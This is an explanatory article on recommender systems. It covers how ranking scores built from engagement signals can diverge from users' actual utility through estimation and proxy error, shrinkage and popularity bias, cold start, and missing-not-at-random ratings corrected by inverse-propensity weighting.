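# The gap between measured and actual user utility in recommender systems

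## What does a recommender maximise, and how can that differ from what the user gets?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through and shows them to a particular user. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube or TikTok and arrange the products on a shop's front page. Most compute a score for each user and item, which stands for how much the user will value the item, and show the items with the highest scores.

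In a much-cited survey, Gediminas Adomavicius and Alexander Tuzhilin assumed a utility function that gives the usefulness of every item to every user, and defined recommendation as finding the item with the highest utility for each user. Sun (2025), in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?*, revisits this definition and notes how the evidence for utility has changed. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin expected users' ratings to represent utility, but most later work infers it from actions such as playing a song or buying a watch. A working system therefore maximises a substitute for the utility in the definition, and what users get depends on how good that substitute is.

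People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, study recommenders because they are very widely used AI systems that optimise inferred preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour these systems optimise and the human goals the predictions should serve. Some alignment researchers also build recommenders. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change. One of the feed's two makers is Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

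### From catalogue to feed

A large platform cannot run its best model on every item each time somebody opens the app. Industrial systems instead work in stages. Fast methods cut the catalogue down to a set of candidates, and slower models then rank them. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025), which reviews 228 papers on systems that companies had tested on live users, gives speed as the reason for this design.

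The usual retrieval method today is the "two-tower" model, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) traces back to an older technique, matrix factorisation. Both represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, and score a user-item pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the lists had only two entries, one for romance and one for comedy, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Matrix factorisation typically uses 20 to 100 entries and learns them from past behaviour, so they need not match recognisable categories like these. In a two-tower model, one neural network produces the user's list and another produces the item's.

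The platform then ranks the remaining items. Because there are fewer of them, it can use a model that needs more computation per item. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this model commonly predicts several behaviours at once. In *ReAlign* (2026), for example, clicks, watch time, likes and shares each have their own predictor, and an item's value is the weighted sum of the predictions.

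X's recommender is unusually well documented because the company, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 release builds the "For You" timeline. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the probability that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives a base score, which further multipliers adjust. With the default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its base score. After another round of filters, the system mixes the top posts with advertisements and account suggestions.

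Written out, the base score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one behaviour and each w is its weight. Twitter published its version in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this a first for a major social media platform. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list some of the weights from that year: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost, 0.5 for a like. The 2025 code leaves the production weights out. X has since released a newer system, which ranks posts with a transformer adapted from the language model Grok, according to the notes that X (2026) supplies with the code. Li and Gao report that this system keeps the weighted sum, and that the weights X published for it in August 2026 cut the reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

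Such a cut can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model gives one post a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 20% of a like. Under the 2023 weights it scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. Another post, with chances of 0.5%, 10% and 40%, scores about 0.37 and ranks lower. If the reply weight falls to 5.0 and the other two stay the same, the scores become 0.25 and about 0.33, so the second post now ranks higher, although neither the user nor the model's predictions have changed. The effect across a whole feed may be slight. When Li and Gao applied the August weights to their reconstruction of the older system, the new ordering had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one.

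Li and Gao distinguish predicting how a user will react, which is forecasting, from setting how much each reaction counts, which is a judgement by the platform. Forecasts can eventually be checked against data on the user's behaviour. The weights can't be tested this way, and nothing in the pipeline forces them to match what a post is worth to the person reading it. Platforms also have their own aims. Zou and Sun found that shopping sites typically aim to raise the total value of sales, and that news and music services aim to get people to spend more time and come back.

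### What the system has to go on

Explicit feedback is evidence of preference that a user gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is recorded behaviour from which the system infers preference, such as a click, a purchase or the number of seconds a video stayed on screen. Each such behaviour is called an engagement signal. Recommenders mostly use implicit feedback because it requires no effort from the user and they can collect it continuously. Ziv Epstein, who led a study of X's feed, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

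Both kinds are sparse. In a table with a row for every user, a column for every item, and a mark wherever a user has interacted with an item, almost every cell is blank. Someone who has watched 5,000 videos on a service that holds a million has filled half a percent of their row. In Sun's account of the classic task, the recommender predicts the values of the blank cells.

Some marks are far rarer than others. *UniRec*, a method for combining predicted signals, was trained on logs from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou.

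*UniRec* (2026) combines seven signals, of which the most common is positive in 38.2% of records and the rarest in 0.2%. Signals closer to a user's considered opinion also tend to be scarce. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, who named the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers to using signals other than engagement. The signals of considered opinion that do exist are also an unrepresentative sample of what users think.

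### Two errors inside one number

Latent utility, u, is how much an item is worth to a particular user. The expected signal, m, is the score the item would get if the system knew the true probability of every behaviour in its formula. Estimated utility, û, is the score the system actually computes and uses to rank items.

All three have to be on one scale before anyone can subtract them. Raw scores have no natural unit: doubling every weight in X's formula doubles every score and leaves the feed as it was. To say that an estimate is "one point too high", somebody must first fix a rule that turns scores into units of utility. With that rule in place,

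û − u = (û − m) + (m − u).

The equation holds because m cancels, and it is useful because the two brackets have different causes. Estimation error, û − m, arises when the system mispredicts the user's behaviour because its data are few or unrepresentative. Proxy error, m − u, is the difference between the behaviour itself, however well the system forecasts it, and what the item is worth. In a weighted sum, correct forecasts bring the estimation error to zero whatever the weights are. They don't change the proxy error, which depends only on the true probabilities, the weights and u.

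More data therefore reduces the estimation error but not the proxy error. Suppose people like this user click on a certain headline 30% of the time, and most of them regret it. With 100 observations, the system's estimate of the click rate will typically be off by four or five percentage points. With 10,000, it will be off by about half a point. A million more would make the estimate almost exact, but they still wouldn't show that people regretted clicking. Even the click-rate estimate improves this way only if the sample is representative. If the sample is skewed, more data gives a more precise wrong answer. Asking people whether they were glad they clicked could help, but their answers would be a new signal, with a new m and its own proxy error.

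Outside a simulation, researchers cannot observe u directly, and *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015) shows that the available checks can mislead. It simulated a market in which users' real preferences were known, and compared the recommender's accuracy against purchases with its accuracy against those preferences. As users relied less on the recommender and chose more products themselves, accuracy against purchases fell and accuracy against preferences rose. Purchases that the recommender itself caused had inflated its score on the usual test, accuracy against purchases.

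### The gap and the loss

Take three videos, A, B and C, and one user.

| Video | Latent utility u | Expected signal m | Estimate û | Estimation error û − m | Proxy error m − u | Total error û − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The system shows B, which has the highest estimate. That estimate is 1.5 too high, with 0.5 coming from estimation error and 1 from proxy error. This 1.5 is the measurement gap for the item shown. The utility loss is the latent utility of the best available item minus that of the item recommended. Here it is 2, because A, the best item available, is worth 5 to the user and B is worth 3.

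Predicting m perfectly (û = m) would not have helped this user, because the scores would be 3, 4 and 2 and B would still rank first. Removing the proxy error but keeping the estimation error would make the scores 4, 3.5 and 2, and A would rank first. With other numbers, estimation error could be the cause of the wrong ranking, so the example doesn't show which error is worse in practice.

Either the gap or the loss can also be zero when the other is not. If the system adds 10 to each correct estimate, every estimate is badly wrong, but the order is the same and the user loses nothing. A uniform overestimate does no harm as long as the system uses its scores only for ranking. If the estimates for A, B and C are instead 2, 3 and 1, the system shows B and its estimate for B is correct, so the gap is zero. The user still loses 2 because the system has undervalued A.

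A little algebra shows why. When the system shows B and A was the best choice,

utility loss = (error on B − error on A) − (estimate of B − estimate of A).

In the table, that is (1.5 + 3) − (4.5 − 2) = 2. Any amount added equally to all the estimates cancels out in both brackets. A difference between errors hurts the user, and here the larger error belongs to A, a video the user never saw. A survey that asks people only about the items in their feed can measure the gap for those items, but measuring the loss also requires some information about what the feed left out.

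### Which utility?

We have not yet said what u represents. It could be how much the user enjoys the video while watching, whether the user is glad on reflection to have spent the time, or a longer-term benefit, such as what the user learned or how well the user slept.

The size of the gap depends on whether utility means enjoyment or considered approval, even if the system and everyone's behaviour stay the same. Suppose B is an hour of street-fight clips, and the 3 in the table is the user's enjoyment of it. If the user's considered approval of B is only 1, measuring utility by approval raises the proxy error on B from 1 to 3 and the total error from 1.5 to 3.5. If the user's approval of A is 5, the same as their enjoyment of it, the loss doubles to 4.

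Published work defines utility in different ways. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures value as the additional engagement that recommendations produce. It models users' choices, though it says that better retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) uses the term "true user utility" and estimates its expected value, because it can't be computed for items without feedback. The unknown in that estimate is whether the user would interact with the item. If utility means interaction, there is no proxy error by definition, only estimation error. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) comes closer to latent utility as defined here. Its simulated users know only part of an item's value to them beforehand,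 and the recommender has to estimate the total value.

Lerman argues for distinguishing behaviour from preference and value, since what people choose may not reflect what they value. Enjoyment, approval and benefit also differ in how hard they are to observe. A platform can ask about enjoyment as soon as a video ends. Measuring approval takes a more careful question and perhaps a day's delay. Benefit may take months to appear, by which time the user has seen thousands of other items. De Pasquale and colleagues say that optimising for long-term outcomes remains difficult in practice because data are sparse and feedback is delayed.

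## What does a system assume about users who have given little feedback?

A recommender that has a user's feedback on only half a percent of items still has to score the rest. It assumes that the missing feedback would follow the same patterns as the feedback it has, and that a user it knows little about resembles the average user. Both assumptions work well for most people, but the second fails worst for people with unusual tastes.

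### Filling in the blanks

In matrix factorisation, call the user's list of numbers x and the item's list y, so that the estimated rating is x·y. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe how a system learns these lists from the ratings it has. In a common form, it looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

sum over known ratings of (r − x·y)² + λ(sum over users of |x|² + sum over items of |y|²)

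The first part is the squared error on the ratings r that users have given. The second is the regularisation term, which penalises large numbers in the lists. Without it, a model with 50 numbers per user could reproduce a user's three ratings exactly and still make predictions that are far off for everything else. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and engineers usually choose it by testing several values on held-back ratings.

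The system must estimate both the user lists and the item lists. One common procedure holds the item lists fixed and solves for the best user lists, then holds those fixed and solves for the item lists, and repeats until the numbers barely change. The system can then compute x·y for every blank cell. Two users who rated the same twenty films alike will get similar lists, so one user's rating of a twenty-first film affects the estimate for the other.

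Earlier systems filled in missing ratings with guesses before fitting a model. Koren and colleagues warn that bad guesses can distort the data considerably, and recommend fitting the model only to known ratings. That approach still assumes that the ratings people gave resemble those they would have given to everything else.

Much of the variation in ratings doesn't depend on the match between user and item, so the model also includes an overall average and an offset for each user and item. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 less than other people. The first estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9, and x·y adjusts it for Joe's tastes. For a user who has rated nothing, the penalty sets both the user's offset and the list x to zero. Every such user therefore gets the same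 estimate for *Titanic*, 4.2, and the same ranking, with the best-rated films at the top.

### "Never clicked" as weak evidence

Clicks and viewing records pose a different problem, because they contain almost no negative cases. A model fitted only to what people watched could score perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, dealt with this by bringing in the blanks as weak evidence of dislike. Their data came from about 300,000 television set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes over four weeks, and viewers had watched about 0.6% of the possible pairs. The method sets a target t of 1 for every programme a user watched and 0 for every other, and minimises

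sum over all pairs of c(t − x·y)² + the same kind of penalty, with c = 1 + αr

Here r is the number of times the user watched the programme and c is the confidence in the target. Hu and colleagues found that α = 40 worked well. A programme watched once then has confidence 41 and a programme never watched has confidence 1, so an error on the first counts 41 times as much as an equal error on the second. Confidence in a target of zero is low because the viewer may not have known that the programme existed, or may have been watching another channel. A viewing may not reflect interest either, since people leave the television on. Hu and colleagues therefore halved the value of the third show after a change of channel and cut the value of the fifth by 99%.

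To test the method, they ranked all programmes for each user and checked where the list had placed the new programmes that the user watched the following week. The average position was 16.5% of the way down when they ranked by popularity alone, 10.5% with targets but no confidence weights, and 8.6% with both. The method was much less accurate for unpopular programmes than for popular ones. Among users, it was clearly less accurate only for those with almost no viewing history.

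Hu and colleagues gave every unwatched programme the same confidence, and suggested that a more careful method would account for why the user had not watched it. Current production systems partly do this through their choice of negative examples, the items a model learns to rank below those the user chose. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-tower model at Yandex, trained on more than 300 billion interactions from a music streaming service. The model learns to pick out each item a user engaged with from 8,192 random items and 8,192 that other users chose in the same training batch. It therefore treats an unplayed item only as less likely than the one the user chose. Popular items appear too often among other users' choices, which would lower their scores unfairly, so the training corrects for each item's frequency.

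The ranking model for the Disney+ homepage also learns from random titles. Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *DRanker* that the model's output therefore scores how well a title fits the user, not the probability that the user would watch it if they saw it. Titles that users saw and ignored would be better evidence of dislike than titles they never saw, but matching the display logs to the viewing logs required too many resources at first. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a system that uses such evidence. It pairs an item that the user engaged with and one from the same session that they did not, and adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ is the score of the engaged item and s₂ is the score of the other. The penalty is 0.13 if the engaged item leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. This evidence exists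 only for items that the system showed.

### Shrinkage

The regularisation term also decides how much a user's own feedback counts. Take the simplest case, in which the system estimates one number, a user's taste for one genre, from n pieces of feedback. If it minimises the squared error plus a penalty for straying from the group average, the answer is

estimate = w × (user's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average)

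with w = n/(n + λ). The λ that gives the smallest average error is σ²/τ², so

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

where σ² is the noise in one piece of feedback and τ² is the variation in taste between users. Statisticians call this shrinkage: an estimate based on little data moves towards the average of a larger group. The noisier the feedback, the more of it a user has to give before it counts. The more people differ, the sooner the system should believe the individual.

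The formula depends on counting the penalty once per user, as Hu and colleagues do. Koren and colleagues' learning rule applies the penalty at every rating, which in this simple case would shrink every user's estimate by the same proportion, however much feedback they had given.

Now suppose that a user's true taste for a niche genre is 2, the group average is 0, σ² is 4 and τ² is 1. If the user's feedback averages 2, the estimate grows like this:

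| Pieces of feedback | Weight w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

Suppose popular items are worth 1 to everyone, and the system has estimated this accurately from millions of observations. It will rank the niche genre above them only after more than four pieces of feedback on the genre. It may never collect that much, because its estimate for the genre starts at 0, so it shows popular items instead and gets no feedback that would change the estimate. Each time, the user gets 1 less in utility than the genre would have provided. The user could break this loop by searching for the genre, or the system could do so by deliberately showing items whose value is uncertain.

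The feedback in this example is right on average, so there is no proxy error, and using shrinkage is not a statistical mistake. With two observations per user, shrinkage cuts the mean squared error from 2, using each user's own average, to 0.67. Across all users the errors cancel, since the estimates are too low for people who love the genre and too high for people who hate it. But the user in the example has an expected squared error of 2 with either method. Their own average would be too high as often as too low, whereas the shrunken estimate is on average 1.33 too low. Shrinkage increases the expected squared error for anyone with a stronger taste than this.

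Estimates shrunk toward the group average can be right on average over all users and still be wrong in a predictable direction for everyone with unusual tastes. Signing up more users doesn't help, because their data only make the group average more precise. An accuracy test that averages over users won't reveal the problem either, and would favour the shrunken estimates.

### Who gets the poor estimates

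Popularity bias is the tendency of recommenders to show already popular items more than users' tastes justify. Sparse data are enough to produce it. *Why not Collaborative Filtering in Dual View?* (Guo, Lian and Zhou, 2026) examines how reliably matrix factorisation can distinguish an item the user would like from one they would not. If the noise in an item's list of N interactions falls no faster than 1/N, the signal-to-noise ratio has a ceiling proportional to √N. The ceiling for an item with 100 interactions is therefore a tenth of that for an item with 10,000. Rescaling the scores by popularity, a common remedy, does not remove this limit. Noise alone would make the ranking of obscure items erratic, but combined with shrinkage it favours popular items, because they have enough data to keep their high scores.

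Users with little interest in popular items get worse predictions. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) divided the users of three entertainment datasets into three groups by their interest in popular items and ran two algorithms on each dataset. The group with the least interest had the largest error in predicting recorded feedback in every case, and the difference was statistically significant. In a simulation, where utility is known, *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) found much lower utility for niche consumers than for mainstream ones. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves for a simplified model that, in the extreme case, the system loses all information about the minority's tastes and gives them popular items they do not like.

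A niche taste can still be easy to predict, such as a taste for only one obscure director's films, once the system has detected it. *Quantifying User Coherence* (Soumm, Fournier Montgieux and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of a user's history. Surprise is high if few other people chose the same items. Conditional surprise is high if the items rarely occur together in other people's histories, and the paper calls such users incoherent. For example, a person who watched *Frozen*, *Joker* and *Avatar* has a popular but incoherent history. For a pair of items, conditional surprise is −log of the share of one item's audience that also chose the other, so a share of one half gives 0.7 and a share of 1% gives 4.6. A user's score is the average over all pairs in their history.

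Soumm and colleagues ran seven algorithms on nine datasets. They held back each test user's last interaction and checked whether it appeared among the top 20 recommendations. All the algorithms did badly on incoherent users, and the advantage of complex models over simple ones came mostly from coherent users. The table shows results for weighted matrix factorisation, a relative of Hu and colleagues' method. Each figure is the percentage-point change in hit rate associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the property, holding the other two fixed.

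| Property of the user | Four film datasets | Four shopping datasets | Tourism dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| More incoherent | −24 to −8 | −26 to −13 | −18 |
| More niche | −5 to +4 | −20 to −7 | −3 |
| More interactions | −4 to +12 | +7 to +22 | +15 |

Users with niche tastes are served only slightly worse than others in the film data, but much worse in the shopping data. We would expect this from shrinkage, because the shopping data are far sparser. Users have filled about 3% of the cells in the smaller MovieLens dataset and about 0.01% in the Amazon toys dataset. Sparsity also explains why extra interactions help most in the shopping data.

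Incoherence is a separate problem, because it lowers hit rates even in the denser film data. Some of it may come from shared accounts. Hu and colleagues suspected that their heaviest viewers were several people using one television, and Khokher and colleagues report that a single Disney+ profile often mixes children's viewing with adults'. A low hit rate also doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of utility, since someone with very broad tastes may be hard to predict and still enjoy most of what they get. But the errors lean in one direction here too. On one film dataset, EASE, a method that learns which items go together, tended to recommend sets that were more coherent than the users' own histories.

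A minority's most active members can supply some of the missing information about its tastes. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that data from very active niche users improved recommendations, both for niche users and overall, more than data from niche users with little activity. Giving the very active niche users extra weight in training increased accuracy and reduced popularity bias.

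### Can item content stand in for feedback?

A new user or item with no history is called a cold start, and the usual remedy is to use other information, such as an item's description or a user's age. In the shrinkage formula, this replaces the average of all users with the average of a more similar group. Suppose other information shows that the user in the example belongs to a group whose average taste for the niche genre is 1.5, with a variance of only 0.25. The system now ranks the genre above the popular items before the user has given any feedback on it. Members whose tastes differ from the rest of the group get worse recommendations as a result. If a member's true taste is 0.5, the system keeps showing the genre until it has more than 16 pieces of feedback. It can collect that feedback because, unlike before, it is showing the genre.

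How much other information about a new user helps depends on how much it reveals about their taste. Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, ranked 50 candidates for each of 500 users from each of several datasets. Each user had liked three of the candidates. A random ranking would place 20% of the liked items in the top ten. On film data, given only a user's age, gender and occupation, the language model GPT-4.1 reached 27%, and the best text-embedding model, which turns descriptions into lists of numbers and compares them, reached 25%. With one film the user had liked, these figures rose to 39% and 47%. Profiles were more useful for recommending jobs, where the same embedding model reached 52% when the profile included a work history. Newer language models would probably rank better than GPT-4.1, released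 in April 2025, but age, gender and occupation may reveal little about taste in films. Knowing one film the user had liked helped far more, which is also why some services ask new users a few questions.

Many recent recommenders are built on a language model, in the hope that its general knowledge will make up for missing feedback. *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such systems on toys, short videos and games. For new users, the researchers kept between one and ten past interactions. OneRec, among the best of the eight, put the right toy in its top ten for 8.0% of established users and 6.0% of new ones. With new items the rate fell from 8.0% to 0.4%, and it fell similarly on the other two datasets. The new users were easier cases than many real ones, because the researchers had first removed everyone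 with fewer than five interactions.

The collapse on new items comes from how these systems generate recommendations. Systems like OneRec produce a short sequence of codes that describe an item's characteristics, and at each step they may only choose codes that lead to an existing item. In one version of TIGER, another of the eight, there were 256 options for the first code, about 35 for the second and little more than one for the third. Training favours codes that lead to familiar items, and after a wrong first code the system has almost no way to reach a new one. Larger language models improved the results a little but didn't close the gap. Using titles instead of codes helped a lot with new items. One such system found 3.1% of the new toys and 4.2% of the familiar ones, but it was only about half as accurate as OneRec on familiar items.

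Companies report gains for new users in live tests. *Trinity* (2026), a system for new users of Microsoft's MSN, increased time spent by 5.6% in a five-day test in August 2025. Time spent is an engagement signal, so it doesn't show how much more the new users got out of the service.

The Disney+ model represents each title partly by a language model's encoding of its synopsis, genre and cast, but early versions still recommended a small set of popular titles to nearly every profile. Khokher and colleagues then added a small network that treats watching an unpopular title as a sign of real interest and watching a popular one as conformity. The share of a user's top 100 recommendations that were also among the day's 50 most popular titles fell from about 10% to 5%. Accuracy on past viewing also fell, from about 0.035 to 0.028 on a standard measure. In the live test, the network's effect depended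 on which of two formulas the system used to combine its predictions. With one formula, engagement rose over the old system by 0.48% with the network and 0.41% without it. With the other formula, it rose by 0.35% with the network and 0.43% without it. Of the four versions, Disney deployed the one with the largest gain in engagement and the smallest gain in the diversity of titles.

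## What goes wrong when some opinions are more likely to be recorded than others?

Shrinkage helps when there is too little feedback, but not when the feedback comes mostly from people of one opinion. If people who like a film are ten times as likely to rate it as people who dislike it, its average rating will be too high no matter how many ratings it collects. Estimates for new users will also be too high, because they start from the average.

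### Two filters

The system chooses which items to show, and the user chooses which of them to watch and whether to rate them. Both choices affect which opinions a recommender can learn from. Exposure bias is the distortion caused by the system's choice, since people can respond only to what they have seen. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) classifies exposure bias and popularity bias as selection by the model, and the effect of clickbait as self-selection by users. A company can log the probability that its software would show an item, but it has no log of how likely a user was to rate a film they hated.

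Data are missing not at random when the chance of recording an opinion depends on the opinion itself. Other gaps are less of a problem. If a fault deletes one rating in ten, regardless of the rating, the average of the rest is still about right. If the gaps depend on something the system has recorded, such as a user's age, the system can manage them by comparing people of the same age.

Suppose 100 people have seen a film. Twenty would give it five stars, and each of them rates it with probability 0.5. The other 80 would give it one star, but each of them rates it with probability only 0.05.

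| Opinion | Viewers | Chance of rating | Ratings recorded | Viewers per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 star | 80 | 0.05 | 4 | 20 |

Suppose 20 of 100 viewers would give an item 5 stars and the other 80 would give it 1 star, but only 10 of the first group and 4 of the second submit a rating. The recorded average is (10 × 5 + 4 × 1)/14 = 3.86, while the true average is (20 × 5 + 80 × 1)/100 = 1.8. With a million viewers who submit ratings at the same rates, the system would have about 140,000 ratings. The random variation in the recorded average would fall from about 0.5 stars to 0.005, but the average would still be about 3.86.

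An error like this does harm because its size differs between items. Suppose everyone who sees a second film would give it three stars. Its recorded average is 3 no matter who rates it, so the system ranks it below the first film. New users then get a film they would rate 1.8 on average instead of one they would rate 3.

Everyone within a group agrees in this example, so personalisation helps if the system can tell the two kinds of viewer apart. Members of real groups agree less. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) point out that a system can correctly identify the people most similar to a user and still predict wrongly, because it uses ratings only from those who chose to rate the item.

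### Counting each rating for the people who stayed silent

The last column of the table suggests a correction. Each one-star rating comes from one of 20 viewers who thought the same, so it should count 20 times, and each five-star rating should count twice. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method to recommenders from causal inference, where researchers use it to estimate the effect of a medical treatment that some patients were likelier to get than others. The probability of recording a given piece of feedback is its propensity, p, and the inverse-propensity estimate of the average is

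(1/N) × sum over recorded ratings of r/p

where N is the number of people, including those who did not rate. For the film this gives (10 × 5/0.5 + 4 × 1/0.05)/100 = (100 + 80)/100 = 1.8. The estimate is right on average because a rating r appears with probability p and counts as r/p when it does, so its expected contribution is p × r/p = r.

The same weights can correct a test of a recommender's accuracy. Schnabel and colleagues took a small film dataset, filled in every missing rating by computer, and then revealed 5% of the table, with high ratings more likely to appear. They compared two sets of predictions, one that gave five stars to some one-star films and another that gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Estimates from the unweighted revealed ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, so the set that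 would have recommended films people hated looked far more accurate. With the weights, the estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true errors.

The system can also use weights in training. In matrix factorisation, it divides each squared error by the rating's propensity (the probability that the rating is recorded), so that a rarely recorded kind of complaint gets more weight to make up for the similar complaints that are missing.

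### Where the weights fail

Reweighting cannot correct for items the system never shows. If the 80 people who would hate the film never see it, the only ratings available to reweight are fives. The method requires every user-item pair to have some chance of producing feedback, but a recommender that always shows the highest-scoring items gives most pairs no chance.

Very small propensities make the estimate erratic. Suppose the people who hate the film rate it with probability 0.005. In about two-thirds of samples of 100 viewers, none of them rates it, and the formula gives about 1.0 because it counts the missing 80 as zeros. In most of the other samples, one of them gives a one-star rating, which is counted as 200 people and raises the estimate to about 3.0. A company has only one sample, so its estimate can be far off even though the average over many samples is still 1.8.

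Engineers commonly steady the estimate in two ways. One is self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This usually reduces the variation but adds a small bias, and a sample without any low ratings would now give 5.0. The other is clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.05, each one-star rating counts for 20 people instead of 200, and in a large sample the self-normalised estimate settles at 3.86. That is closer to the true average of 1.8 than the unweighted average of 4.85 is, but still much too high.

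Propensities that depend on the unseen opinion are a different problem, because they can't be estimated from the recorded data alone. The system in the original example has 10 fives, 4 ones and 86 blanks. It would have the same data if about 71 people loved the film, about 29 hated it, and everyone had a 0.14 probability of rating it. In that case, the recorded average of 3.86 would be correct.

Schnabel and colleagues offer two ways to estimate propensities, the probabilities that opinions are recorded. One predicts who rates what from recorded characteristics, such as a user's age or whether the shop promoted an item. This works only if, once those characteristics are accounted for, the opinion doesn't affect whether the user records it. The other needs a small random sample of opinions. Suppose 100 people watch a film and four give it one star. If the sample shows that 80% of viewers would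 give one star, the propensity of a one-star rating is 4/80 = 0.05.

Rough propensities can still be useful. If the system used 0.1 instead of 0.05 for the one-star ratings, its self-normalised estimate would be 2.33, much closer to the truth than 3.86. In the simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, tests with roughly estimated propensities were always at least as accurate as tests with no weights. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), however, says that the true propensities are often impossible to know in real systems.

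Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, study how a platform can estimate the average opinion when it knows only a lower limit on people's chance of rating. One of their methods, for when the number of people who didn't rate is also unknown, takes the midpoint of two averages. The first is calculated as if people with high opinions were as over-represented as the limit allows, and the second as if people with low opinions were. In the film example, if nobody is less than a tenth as likely to rate as anybody else, the two averages are 1.8 and 4.85 and the midpoint is 3.3. The midpoint limits the worst possible error, but the wide range shows that 14 ratings give little information when nobody knows who gave them.

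### What random and nearly complete ratings revealed

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking people about items chosen at random. In 2006, Marlin and colleagues had 5,400 listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, each rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among these songs than among those the same people had already rated while using the service. The survey setting doesn't seem to be the reason, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song before, and the two ratings agreed well. The study's dataset, known as Yahoo R3, is still a standard test.

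From 400 of these listeners, the researchers estimated that a one-star opinion had a 1.4% chance of reaching the database and a five-star opinion had a 22.5% chance, a ratio of 16 to 1. The listeners themselves reported a much smaller difference. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", and 78% said the same about songs they hated, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about. They may have misjudged their habits, but LaunchCast also let users steer their station towards music they liked, so they would seldom have heard songs they hated. Much of the 16 to 1 ratio may therefore come from which songs listeners heard and not from a reluctance to give low ratings.

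Correcting for the difference greatly improved predictions. When predicting ratings of the random songs, a model that treated the gaps as random was off by 1.21 stars on average, while the same kind of model given the estimated probabilities was off by 0.71. Making the uncorrected model more complex improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse. When the model learned the probabilities mainly from the ordinary ratings, its error stayed well above 0.71.

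Schnabel and colleagues tested weighted matrix factorisation on the same data. They used 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities, and weighting reduced the mean squared error on the rest from 1.89 to 0.99. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat online and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time they estimated propensities from recorded characteristics alone, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. We would expect a smaller gain without a random sample, though the shoppers may also have been less selective than the radio listeners. Having people rate random items does not correct for who agrees to take part, a problem we discuss with surveys in "How far can a few explicit answers correct the estimate?".

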